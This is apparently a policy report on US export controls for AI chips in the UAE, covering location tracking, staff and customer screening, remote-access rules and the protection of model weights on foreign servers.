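Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are at an authorized location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a free tool that let customers monitor the health of their chips. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips)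 outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, about as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE alone would hold.

G42's cloud company, Core42, seems to fit Nvidia's description of a non-American neocloud, but Oracle and Microsoft do not. BIS wants G42 to become an American company by April 2027. If it does, the requirement, read literally, would no longer apply to Core42. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang also told senators that some customers or countries might not accept the software.

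Some buyers will accept Fleet Intelligence if it gets them chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would install it if that helped its customers win approval. The companies in the UAE that already have approval don't have this incentive.

### A law that would not depend on licenses

Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to do so. It applies to chips sent "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), whether or not the shipment needs a license. It therefore seems to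 cover new chips for G42, Microsoft and the other approved companies in the UAE.

The bill's effect would depend on which mechanism the department chose. It could be a location signal from the chip, an inspection of the site or a statement by the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's own statement would add little to what G42 and Microsoft already promise. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill speaks of "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits. The objection is a good one because the sampling calculation above fails if the owner knows when the inspector is coming.

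The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, Newsroom America reports. Nvidia now requires location software from its foreign customers, so it can hardly maintain that the idea is infeasible. Three companies that develop location technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to Sputnik, and they would profit from it.

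In mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering whether to include the act in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. The final text was due in December. Even if the act became law that month, the department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement, eight months after G42's approval is due to expire. Foster wants to go further in the new year with a bill that would prevent advanced chips from connecting without a valid operating license.

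### G42's plan to show its chips to regulators

In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure their supplies of AI technology. G42 then proposed its own plan for tracking its American chips, the Assurance Compute Framework. The plan centers on a "Common Operating Picture", a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also wants to use cryptographic methods to track the computing work itself, at the level of "tokens". The announcement does not define the term, which in AI usually means the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

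If the framework worked as described, it would be more useful than an annual audit, because it would detect a missing chip in the month it disappeared. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* presents it as a replacement for relying on periodic audits. It would be better to have both, because G42 would run the system that monitors G42, and only an outsider with a list from the sellers could confirm that the system covered every chip.

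In the announcement, G42 wrote that it "intends" to deploy the cryptographic tracking and that the framework "will" provide the view of its chips, but it gave no date for either. It also promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed in Washington to a meeting every few months. G42 made the plan while it still needed licenses for its chips, so it has had less reason to carry it out since July 2026.

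### Who inspects when nobody needs a license?

In an end-use check, BIS sends an official to see whether exported goods are at the stated address and whether the recipient is using them as declared. In the UAE, this job falls to what the Federal Register notice calls an "Export Control Officer presence". The notice does not give the number of officers, who also have to watch for diversion of weapons parts, drone components and other sensitive goods through one of the world's busiest trading hubs. At two minutes per chip, one officer working full time would need about seven months to inspect all of G42's first 35,000 chips. A sample of 300 would take little more than a working day, so even a very small office could do useful checks if it could get into the data center and had a reliable list of the chips.

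US inspectors are less certain to get inside the data centers than they were. A license can require its holder to admit inspectors, as the Data Center VEU scheme did, but the approved companies in the UAE now receive chips without a license. An American official has no authority to enter a building in Abu Dhabi without the company's consent and its government's cooperation. If a company refused, BIS could take it off the approved list or put it on the Unverified List, which is for recipients BIS has been unable to check. Suppliers need a signed statement from a company on the Unverified List before each license-free shipment.

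That leaves several companies with some reason to check where the chips are. According to Martin, Nvidia says it will continue to verify at customers' sites after shipment that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Nvidia has far better records than BIS, but it would be checking on some of its largest customers. Microsoft can audit G42's use of Microsoft technology under their 2024 agreement. OpenAI and Oracle will presumably notice if chips stop working in a cluster they operate, but they would not see G42's spare parts or the servers in its other buildings.

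The Emirati government could inspect too. According to Hussain, the UAE has the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods, and he thinks Washington could use it to stop unauthorized transfers without paying for its own checks. Emirati customs officers are well placed to catch an outsider who tries to ship stolen servers from Dubai, but they would have a conflict of interest if the suspect were G42, Sheikh Tahnoun's company.

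Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Malaysian companies such as YTL can no longer receive these chips without a license, and BIS can make inspections or chip counts a condition of the license. According to Morrison Foerster, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report what they send them. The July rule for the UAE has no such reporting requirement, so under these two rules BIS will get a report when chips go to Microsoft in Malaysia but not when they go to Microsoft in Abu Dhabi.

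## Who may work at these sites, and who may rent the machines?

The US government has set conditions on people as well as hardware, because a company that is not allowed to buy an advanced chip could still use one installed in Abu Dhabi. The operator may rent the chip out without knowing who is behind the account, or an employee may secretly give someone access. The best-documented conditions are in the license that let Microsoft bring advanced chips to the UAE in 2024, though the public knows of them only through unnamed sources.

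### Whom Microsoft had to keep out

Axios reported that Microsoft had to deny site access to personnel from country group D:5 and to anyone on the Entity List. D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under US arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Another source told Axios that Microsoft also had to exclude people under Treasury Department sanctions. For China, the restrictions covered people physically in the country, the Chinese government, and staff of any organization headquartered there.

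A ban on access by people physically in China makes sense only if "access" includes remote login, since someone in China cannot walk into a building in Abu Dhabi. Remote access is also more dangerous than physical access, because an administrator with a password can usually do more harm than a cleaner with a door pass.

The meaning of "from" a D:5 country is less clear. The reported details on China concern where people are and whom they work for, rather than their citizenship. On that reading, a Chinese citizen who lived in Dubai and worked for Microsoft could have had access, but a German who worked for Huawei in Munich could not have. G42 has a stricter rule for its own data centers. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Chinese nationals may not work there.

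### Screening people who have lived in several countries

Nearly 90% of the UAE's population are foreign citizens, and the country imports most of its technical expertise. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI specialists in the UAE were educated there, while over half of those in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% of those in the United States were educated in the country where they work. Employers in Abu Dhabi therefore often have to check work histories from other countries.

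G42 has not published its procedure for screening job applicants. For a sensitive job, an employer would normally check the applicant's passport, compare the name with the Entity List and sanctions lists, and confirm degrees and past jobs. It would also ask for a police certificate from each country where the applicant has lived.

Each of these steps has weaknesses. A name written in Arabic or Chinese can have several English spellings, and a list may contain only one. A police certificate shows convictions, which few spies have. Suppose an engineer spent two years installing Huawei equipment for a small subcontractor in Nairobi. The person checking the file in Abu Dhabi may not recognize the subcontractor's name, and can't contact the firm if it has closed. Intelligence agencies could find out more, but a private company can't search their records.

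Screening also covers a person only up to the day of hiring. Someone may bribe a technician or threaten a relative three years later. Employers guard against this by giving each person as little access as the job needs, logging what administrators do, and requiring two people for the most sensitive tasks. These measures work whatever the technician's background, so they are especially valuable when that background is hard to check. They are harder to apply to repair crews and cleaners, whom an outside firm may replace at short notice.

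### Is nationality a fair test?

A ban on Chinese nationals excludes many people who pose no danger, including some who left China because they disliked its government. It also misses citizens of other countries whom Chinese intelligence recruits. People can also change citizenship, and a passport shows only what its holder is now. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati, according to CSIS.

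The case for the ban is that Chinese citizens face pressure that most other employees do not. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, and the security services can reach relatives who still live in the country. An employer cannot reliably predict how someone would respond to that pressure. Citizenship is also easy to check, so G42 can readily show American officials that it has followed its rule. US export law uses a similar test. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

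Suppose that without such a ban, a site would employ 1,000 people, 20 of them Chinese citizens, and that Chinese intelligence could recruit one in 100 of the Chinese citizens but only one in 1,000 of the others. On average, it would find 0.2 recruits among the Chinese citizens and 0.98 among the others. Excluding the 20 would cut the expected number of recruits by about a sixth, even though each of them is ten times as likely to be recruited as each of the others. The real figures are unknown, but the ban can't remove most of the risk at a site where few applicants are Chinese.

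It would be fairer, and probably safer, to treat nationality as a reason to look more closely at an applicant, but to focus mainly on past employers, debts and unexplained income. The Diffusion Rule's security standard came close to this, because it judged people by their past employers, regardless of nationality. But this vetting takes more time and judgment than checking a passport, and an operator trying to reassure Washington may prefer a simpler rule based on nationality.

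Since July 2026 the companies have been free to decide who works at these sites. The staff conditions in Microsoft's license seem to have lapsed with the rest of the license, and BIS has not replaced them. Neither Microsoft nor G42 has announced that it will hire people it used to exclude.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

A company in Beijing that rents a server abroad receives the results of calculations but not the chip. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. This was a reasonable reading of rules about shipping goods and disclosing technology, but it meant that a data center could legally rent chips to a company in a country where shipping the same chips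 would have required a license.

BIS still controlled the shipment of the chips to the data center, so it could require the recipient to make promises about their use. According to Axios, Microsoft's license prohibited it from using the site and its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. Axios doesn't mention a ban on running finished models for them. Training was probably the greater worry, since a barred customer keeps any model it has trained.

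The training ban may not have hurt Microsoft much. According to CSIS, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors in October 2024 that Microsoft was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training because it had so much demand for running models. The Emirati sites were also meant for running models, so a large training job there would have been unusual for any customer.

### Checking the customer and watching the job

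To enforce a training ban, an operator must know who its customers are. "Know your customer" checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals from opening accounts under false names. A cloud company asks a new business customer for its registration papers, traces who owns it, and asks what it wants the machines for. Later the company can compare these answers with the customer's behavior. If a firm that claimed to design furniture in Kuala Lumpur pays from a bank account in Shenzhen and wants 1,000 chips for three months, the cloud company should call the firm to ask why.

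Documents that G42 showed the CSIS researchers described "rigorous" checks of this kind, especially of customers who train frontier models. That focus is sensible because staff time is limited and a customer renting four chips can't do much with them. A G42 executive also complained that customers were leaving for companies with less strict controls. Some presumably wanted a lower price, but a customer with something to hide would leave too, and would face fewer checks at the new provider.

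The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published a similar requirement for buyers in China. When it began considering H200 sales there in January 2026, it made customer checks against unauthorized remote access one of its conditions. For several months after the July rule, BIS therefore asked buyers in China for safeguards that it no longer required of G42.

The other check on large training jobs, G42's monitoring of computing load, doesn't require reading the customer's data. An operator can see how many chips are busy and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much traffic passes between them. Traffic is a useful sign of training because the chips in a conventional training run constantly exchange results.

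But training is harder to distinguish from ordinary use than it used to be. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good attempts. While the model writes its attempts, the chips behave much as they do when answering ordinary users. A customer can also split the work among several accounts. Monitoring therefore works best as a reason to ask a customer more questions, and the operator needs someone whose job is to ask them.

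### A Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore

Suppose a Chinese AI company's Singapore subsidiary asks to rent 2,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi for three months to train a language model. Buying the chips would require a license because its parent is Chinese, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) advises exporters to trace a buyer's ownership all the way up. But the subsidiary is renting, so whether it gets access depends on what the operator finds out about it and what the operator is then required to do.

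| Check | If the subsidiary names its parent | If it hides its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing names with US blacklists | Catches it only if the parent or the subsidiary is listed | Misses it unless the subsidiary itself is listed |
| Tracing ownership | Catches it | Catches it only if company registers or other records reveal the parent |
| Training ban in the 2024 license | Probably applies, though the reported wording doesn't mention subsidiaries | Applies in the same way, but the operator doesn't know it |
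| Monitoring load | Shows a large training run | Shows the same run, which may lead the operator to ask again about ownership |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Requires a license | Requires a license if the operator knows about the parent or has reason to know |

Tracing a customer's ownership is the most important check, because the others either depend on its result or can only give a reason to repeat it. It is also fairly easy to defeat. A parent company could have a friendly businessman in Singapore hold the shares in his own name, or use a holding company in a place where ownership records are closed to the public. An operator can ask for audited accounts, look up the directors' other companies and see who pays the bills, but it might still be wrong about a customer that hides its ownership carefully.

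A middleman makes the problem harder. If a Malaysian cloud company leases the 2,000 chips and rents them to the subsidiary, the operator in Abu Dhabi deals only with the Malaysian company, whose documents may all be in order. The operator can require the middleman by contract to name its customers, but it must then either audit the answers or trust them.

### The law in December 2026

Before November 2026, remote access was legal in most cases unless a license condition forbade it. In May 2025 guidance, BIS had warned about one exception, the rule on training models for weapons or military intelligence. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes announcements on AI chips from the same month. The rule did not cover a Chinese company's commercial chatbot, but license conditions in the UAE did until they apparently lapsed for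 the approved entities in July 2026.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, closed much of this gap. Johnson describes the rule as restricting exports to data centers in embargoed countries, but it covers data centers "wherever located" that provide significant computing power to companies from those countries or Macau. The rule's opening doesn't name the UAE, but BIS put the new control in Part 744 of the EAR, which still binds G42, Microsoft and the other approved entities, so they too should need a license before renting large numbers of chips to a Chinese company.

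The control also applies to chips that are already installed. The EAR treat a change in an item's use within a country as a transfer that can require a license. According to Morrison Foerster, if a data center in Abu Dhabi starts serving a Chinese company on a large scale next year, its owner or operator will need a license, even if it was not a party to the original export. BIS thus regulates renting by controlling how the chips are used, without having to declare that renting is itself an export.

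"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A GB300 is rated at a TPP of roughly 60,000, so the limit is 200 of them, or just under three racks. The subsidiary's 2,000 chips would be ten times that limit.

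A customer below the limit can still do useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia chips that calculate about as fast as the H200. With 760 H200s, the same job would take five months. Companies now train their best models with far more computing power, so the limit should stop a Chinese developer from using one foreign site to compete at the frontier. But BIS counts the chips at one data center, or at several that are linked to work as a unit, so a customer could rent 190 GB300s from each of ten unconnected providers. Training one very large model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could run a separate experiment at each without that problem.

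BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users of social media and online shops, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run these systems can also train a language model. An operator that accepts a Chinese social media company under this exemption will have to find out what the company runs, which is difficult if the company encrypts its work.

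The new rule is broader than the training ban in Microsoft's license because it covers running models as well as training them. It is weaker in other ways, because BIS will consider applications case by case, small rentals need no permission, and an operator breaks the rule only if it knew or had reason to know whom it was serving. BIS does expect data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership, which gives customer checks a legal basis they had lacked in the UAE since July. However, the July rule does not require G42 or Microsoft to send BIS a customer list, so a violation could go unnoticed unless a competitor or an employee reported it.

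BIS has also written that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them. A downgrade would be a serious loss for the UAE, which worked for years to get out of its old country group.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Some details of the rule may change, because BIS issued it without first asking for comments and is accepting them until January 19. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute.

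Congress has considered dealing with remote access more directly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the bill's arrival in the Senate as the latest action. The bill will lapse if the Senate hasn't passed it when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

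The act would let BIS control a foreign person's access to American technology over a network, even if nobody ships or transfers a chip. The 2018 law behind the export rules does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). A company challenging the November rule in court could cite that omission, and the act would remove the argument. The act could also cover servers inside the United States, which the November rule does not seem to reach because nobody exports them. Under that rule alone, a Chinese company turned away in Abu Dhabi might still be able to rent from an American provider in Texas.

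A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow those American cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department about customers they suspect of misusing their services. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could say nothing to keep a large customer.

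## What protects model weights on servers in a foreign country?

Customers who rent time on an AI model normally receive only answers to their questions, while the model's weights stay on the server. The people best placed to copy the weights are those who administer the server and those with physical access to it. When an American developer serves a model from Abu Dhabi, at least some of those people are in Abu Dhabi.

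### Why the weights have to be there

A chip uses the model's weights to generate each small piece of an answer. The weights must be unencrypted at that point, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. The paper is by Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they aren't yet practical for large models. A developer that wants to use Emirati chips therefore has to send the weights to the UAE.

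The developer also has to send many copies of the weights, and a thief needs only one of them. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about eight GB300s, so the 35,000 chips approved for G42 could hold more than 4,000 copies.

The developer could answer Emirati users from Virginia instead. The signal's round trip would take at least 0.11 seconds, and in practice perhaps twice that. This delay hardly matters for a written answer that takes ten seconds, but users would notice it in a spoken conversation. For some customers, the law is a bigger obstacle than the delay. According to CSIS, the UAE's health data law requires companies to store and process health data inside the country unless the government authorizes an exception. A hospital in Dubai that wants an AI model to read patient records therefore generally needs one that runs in the UAE.

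How much a developer would lose from a theft depends on what it does at the site. Training exposes the most, because the site holds an unreleased model, its saved earlier versions, and the code and data used to make it. A thief could take the model and also learn how to build the next one. Researchers need to inspect and change all of this material, so it's hard to lock down. A site that only serves a finished frontier model holds the weights and the software that runs them, and few people need access to either. The loss from theft of an older model depends on whether other developers have published the weights of equally capable models. If they have, there is little reason to steal a closed one.

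The distinction between training and serving is not clear-cut. A developer could use a Gulf site for the part of training in which a model practices on problems, and the site would then hold unreleased weights that the developer kept updating. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sensibly counts both training and running models for research as frontier development.

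### The export control on weights came and went

In May 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company's deal with G42 could move to a second phase in which Microsoft exported model weights. No US rule restricted the export of AI models at the time. Smith gave no firm timeline for the second phase. He said that nobody could yet encrypt weights during use, and that promising ways to do so were at least a year off. Microsoft had considered alternatives, including a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center for the chips and weights that few people could enter.

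The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for such transfers. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the requirement covered exports, reexports and transfers within a country. The rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the "parameters" of advanced models, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarizes it. The threshold was 10^26 calculations during training. G42's 35,000 GB300s could do that many in about a month if they ran at 40% of their rated speed.

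BIS exempted every open-weight model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, however much computation was used to train them. This was a sensible way to treat older models, because the control on each would have ended once open-weight models caught up.

In May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce parts of the rule, including this control, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control, 4E091, stayed in the code until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Before then, the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that the control on weights was still legally in effect, and reported GAO's view that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule can itself be a rule that Congress may review.

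An American developer therefore appears to need no license to send the weights of an ordinary commercial model to the UAE. The developer still can't send them to a company on the Entity List without a license, or knowingly support a weapons program, and a model made specially for military use could fall under other controls. The second phase of the Microsoft deal probably no longer needs Commerce Department approval either, although the companies' own agreement may set terms for it. There is no public sign that this phase has begun.

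BIS can still control weights indirectly by writing conditions about hosted models into a chip license. It could do this for Humain in Saudi Arabia, but not for G42 or the other approved entities in the UAE, which currently need no license. Just Security warned in July 2026 that this loss of oversight might make it harder to protect weights in the Gulf from cyber theft. Protecting weights in the UAE now depends mostly on what developers and operators choose to do.

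### Encryption, and who holds the key

The simplest protection is to encrypt the weights in storage and when they move over a network. This works even against someone who has years of access to the building, as long as the key is kept elsewhere and nobody has left an unencrypted backup within reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief could keep the encrypted file until someone finds a way to break the encryption. That is a serious worry for secrets that last for decades, but a stolen model would probably be obsolete by then.

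The developer can keep the key that decrypts the weights in the United States. When a server in Abu Dhabi starts up, it requests the key from a computer in, say, Virginia, which releases it only if the request meets the developer's conditions. The developer can log every request and refuse new ones if relations with the host break down. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

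Security depends on who runs the key system as well as where it is. A cloud company's built-in service is the most convenient choice, but the cloud company, or a hacker who took over the developer's administrator account, could then bypass the conditions and decrypt the weights. Developers can avoid relying on the cloud company by running their own key system, but they have to build it well and secure its connection to the servers abroad.

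Keeping the decryption key in Virginia doesn't protect the weights on a server that is already running. That server has received the key and decrypted the weights, and refusing its next request for the key won't erase the weights from its memory. Someone with lasting access to the building could therefore try to extract them.

### Protecting a running server

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while a server is using them. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrators can't read, and the server decrypts the weights only there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup with Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips in which the hardware encrypts the processor's memory and the traffic between the chips. The GB300 systems approved for the Gulf use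 an Nvidia main processor instead of an Intel one, so they don't automatically offer the same protection.

Smith's hope of encrypting weights during use has only partly come true. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are still unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because encrypting them there would slow the chip too much. The hardware instead restricts which programs can read that memory, which substantially hinders a hacker or dishonest administrator working over the network.

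Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that designers have accepted less resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, so customers must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. A cloud company can hire the guards and decide who enters at its own site in Virginia, but in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft and Oracle depend on a building that belongs to the G42 group. Confidential computing can keep G42's staff from reading the weights over the network, but it relies on someone to keep unauthorized people away from the servers.

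Researchers have shown that this is a practical problem. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended earlier physical attacks on Intel's protections to its newer server processors. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges the work and repeats that its product is not designed to stop such attacks. AMD, the other main maker of server processors, took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. These attacks require physical access, which an outsider would struggle to get but a repair technician has as part of the job.

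The same research affects remote attestation, which the key system in Virginia uses to check what software is running on a server in Abu Dhabi. The server's hardware measures the software and signs the result with a secret stored in the processor. The key system releases the key only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the approved version, which it won't if someone has altered the software.

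Attestation fails if an attacker can forge the signed result. The researchers said in SecurityWeek that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. A forged result could cause the key system to release the key to an unprotected machine, so keeping the key in the United States doesn't fully make up for poor physical security abroad. The developer can reduce the risk by accepting requests only from servers it has registered and investigating requests that arrive at unexpected times.

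A valid result also shows only that a server is running the approved program, which may have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the cloud company both be able to inspect the source code, and that each build the program independently to confirm that their builds match. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, the developer must also stop releasing keys to it, or an attacker could choose to run it.

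Another defense is to have very few administrators. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff can't log in to customers' machines, and an outside security firm reviewed that claim. Staff at other cloud companies may still be able to copy or reconfigure a server without logging in to it, so a developer also needs to know who can do that. Having fewer administrators gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to bribe, but it doesn't reduce the number of technicians who handle the hardware.

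Shah and Feldman warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance in shared data centers and could swap in altered parts, which they argue is easier overseas. They are mainly concerned about buildings where American and Chinese companies rent space side by side. That shouldn't happen on a campus reserved for approved companies, but any campus needs repairs. An operator can inspect parts before installing them, use tamper-evident cases, and have its own staff escort the technicians. Smith's vault would also help guard against tampering, especially if the American company controlled the door.

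### RAND's five security levels

Whether these defenses are good enough depends on who wants the weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organization. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Example at a Gulf site |
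|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student tries common passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker scans for servers with old software |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A gang bribes a technician |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A foreign intelligence service spends months getting into the network |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major power makes stealing the model a national goal |

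The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. A site's security level depends on its defenses against all of them, so a site with excellent encryption may still rank low if it vets its staff badly.

For SL4 and SL5, the RAND report recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise that protection, so a site can't reach SL4 just by turning on the confidential computing features of their current processors. The report also recommends that the encryption key be created inside the protected area and stay there. At a site in Abu Dhabi, that would mean keeping the key in Abu Dhabi. This makes sense if the hardware can resist a determined attacker with physical access to it, but until it can, a developer may reasonably prefer to hold the key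 in its home country.

G42 and Microsoft representatives told the CSIS researchers that security at the data center they toured matched typical US commercial standards. The researchers questioned whether such standards would be enough to protect data centers in the United States or the host country against state attackers as AI improves. Nobody has published an SL rating for the site.

Later work suggests that SL5, the highest level, is possible, but only for limited uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center designed from the start to run models at SL5, with strictly separated parts and some connections that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. RAND says that companies could build one now with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limits on connectivity,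 software changes and physical access make it unsuitable for general use. A public chatbot with millions of users and frequent updates would be a poor fit. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American AI systems to SL5, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to get there quickly by themselves.

### What developers say about their Gulf sites

tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that OpenAI's eligible business, university and public-sector customers can have their requests processed entirely on chips in the UAE, an option OpenAI otherwise offers only in the United States and Europe. The weights of at least some OpenAI models must therefore be on servers there, whether or not Stargate UAE has begun operating.

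OpenAI calls protecting its models "a continuous commitment" in a statement on its international partnerships. It also says it is working with US export control officials to meet the highest security standards. These are statements of intent, and they would be easier to judge if OpenAI said who can release the keys and what an outside tester had found.

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, but it didn't say which versions. Read literally, the statement means that Anthropic's weights were in the UAE, even though Anthropic has called for keeping advanced chips in democratic countries. But "access" could also mean that applications in the UAE send requests to a Claude model running elsewhere. Microsoft described the safeguards behind its latest chip licenses as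 "updated and stringent" but didn't explain them. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs explains how to protect a model on someone else's servers, but it doesn't discuss the Gulf.

A custom model could add to the security risk if the developer gives its weights to a foreign partner. In early 2026 OpenAI and G42 were discussing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would be fluent in the local dialect and might come with content restrictions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. Developers usually make such a version by training an existing model a little further, so it keeps most of the original's abilities. If OpenAI ran the model and kept the weights to itself, the risk would be much the same as with its other models in the country. If G42 received the weights, it would have most of what someone could gain by stealing the original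 model.

### Keeping the strongest models at home

A developer could keep its best model in the United States and serve foreign customers from there. Export law has long made this simple. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position but didn't entirely reverse it.

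If a developer kept its newest models out of the UAE, it would lose some customers whose data can't leave the country, including hospitals and government agencies. Those that stayed would have to accept an older or smaller model. The Emirati government would probably object too, since it agreed to a 5-gigawatt campus in order to run newer models. The developer would also benefit less from the Gulf's electricity, because its newest models would still have to compete for chips and power at home.

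A less drastic policy would be for the developer to keep each new model in the United States until open-weight models had nearly matched it, then send it to the Gulf. Customers there would get new models later, but a theft would do much less damage. The exemption in the Diffusion Rule worked on the same principle. Brookings recommends asking which models and uses belong in which countries, instead of whether to build abroad at all, and a delay would be one practical answer.

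No US rule requires the delay. If OpenAI held back its newest model for six months and a competitor didn't, Emirati customers could switch to the competitor, and OpenAI would be under pressure to drop the policy. A common rule would solve this, but BIS would have to restore some form of the control on weights that it has just removed.

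## What do the conditions cost in money, time and capacity?

A developer that keeps its newest model out of the Gulf gives up sales there, and the other safeguards also cost money. Nobody has published a total cost. BIS has estimated only the time companies spend on forms, and neither Microsoft nor G42 has disclosed its compliance costs. The available figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added together.

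### Forms, equipment and staff

Paperwork is the smallest cost. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the July 2026 rule would spare companies about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950, or half an hour and $19 per application. By comparison, a single GB300 costs about $29,000, assuming 35,000 of them cost about $1 billion.

BIS counted only the time it takes to submit the form, not the time lawyers spend preparing an application, engineers spend describing the site's security, or executives spend traveling to Washington to argue for approval. Sheikh Tahnoun and G42's executives made that trip repeatedly in 2025, according to Semafor. BIS also expects some paperwork to increase, because companies will use license exceptions more often. It estimates that a submission for an exception takes 1.5 hours on average, three times as long as a license application.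 The main advantage of an exception is that the exporter doesn't have to wait for an answer.

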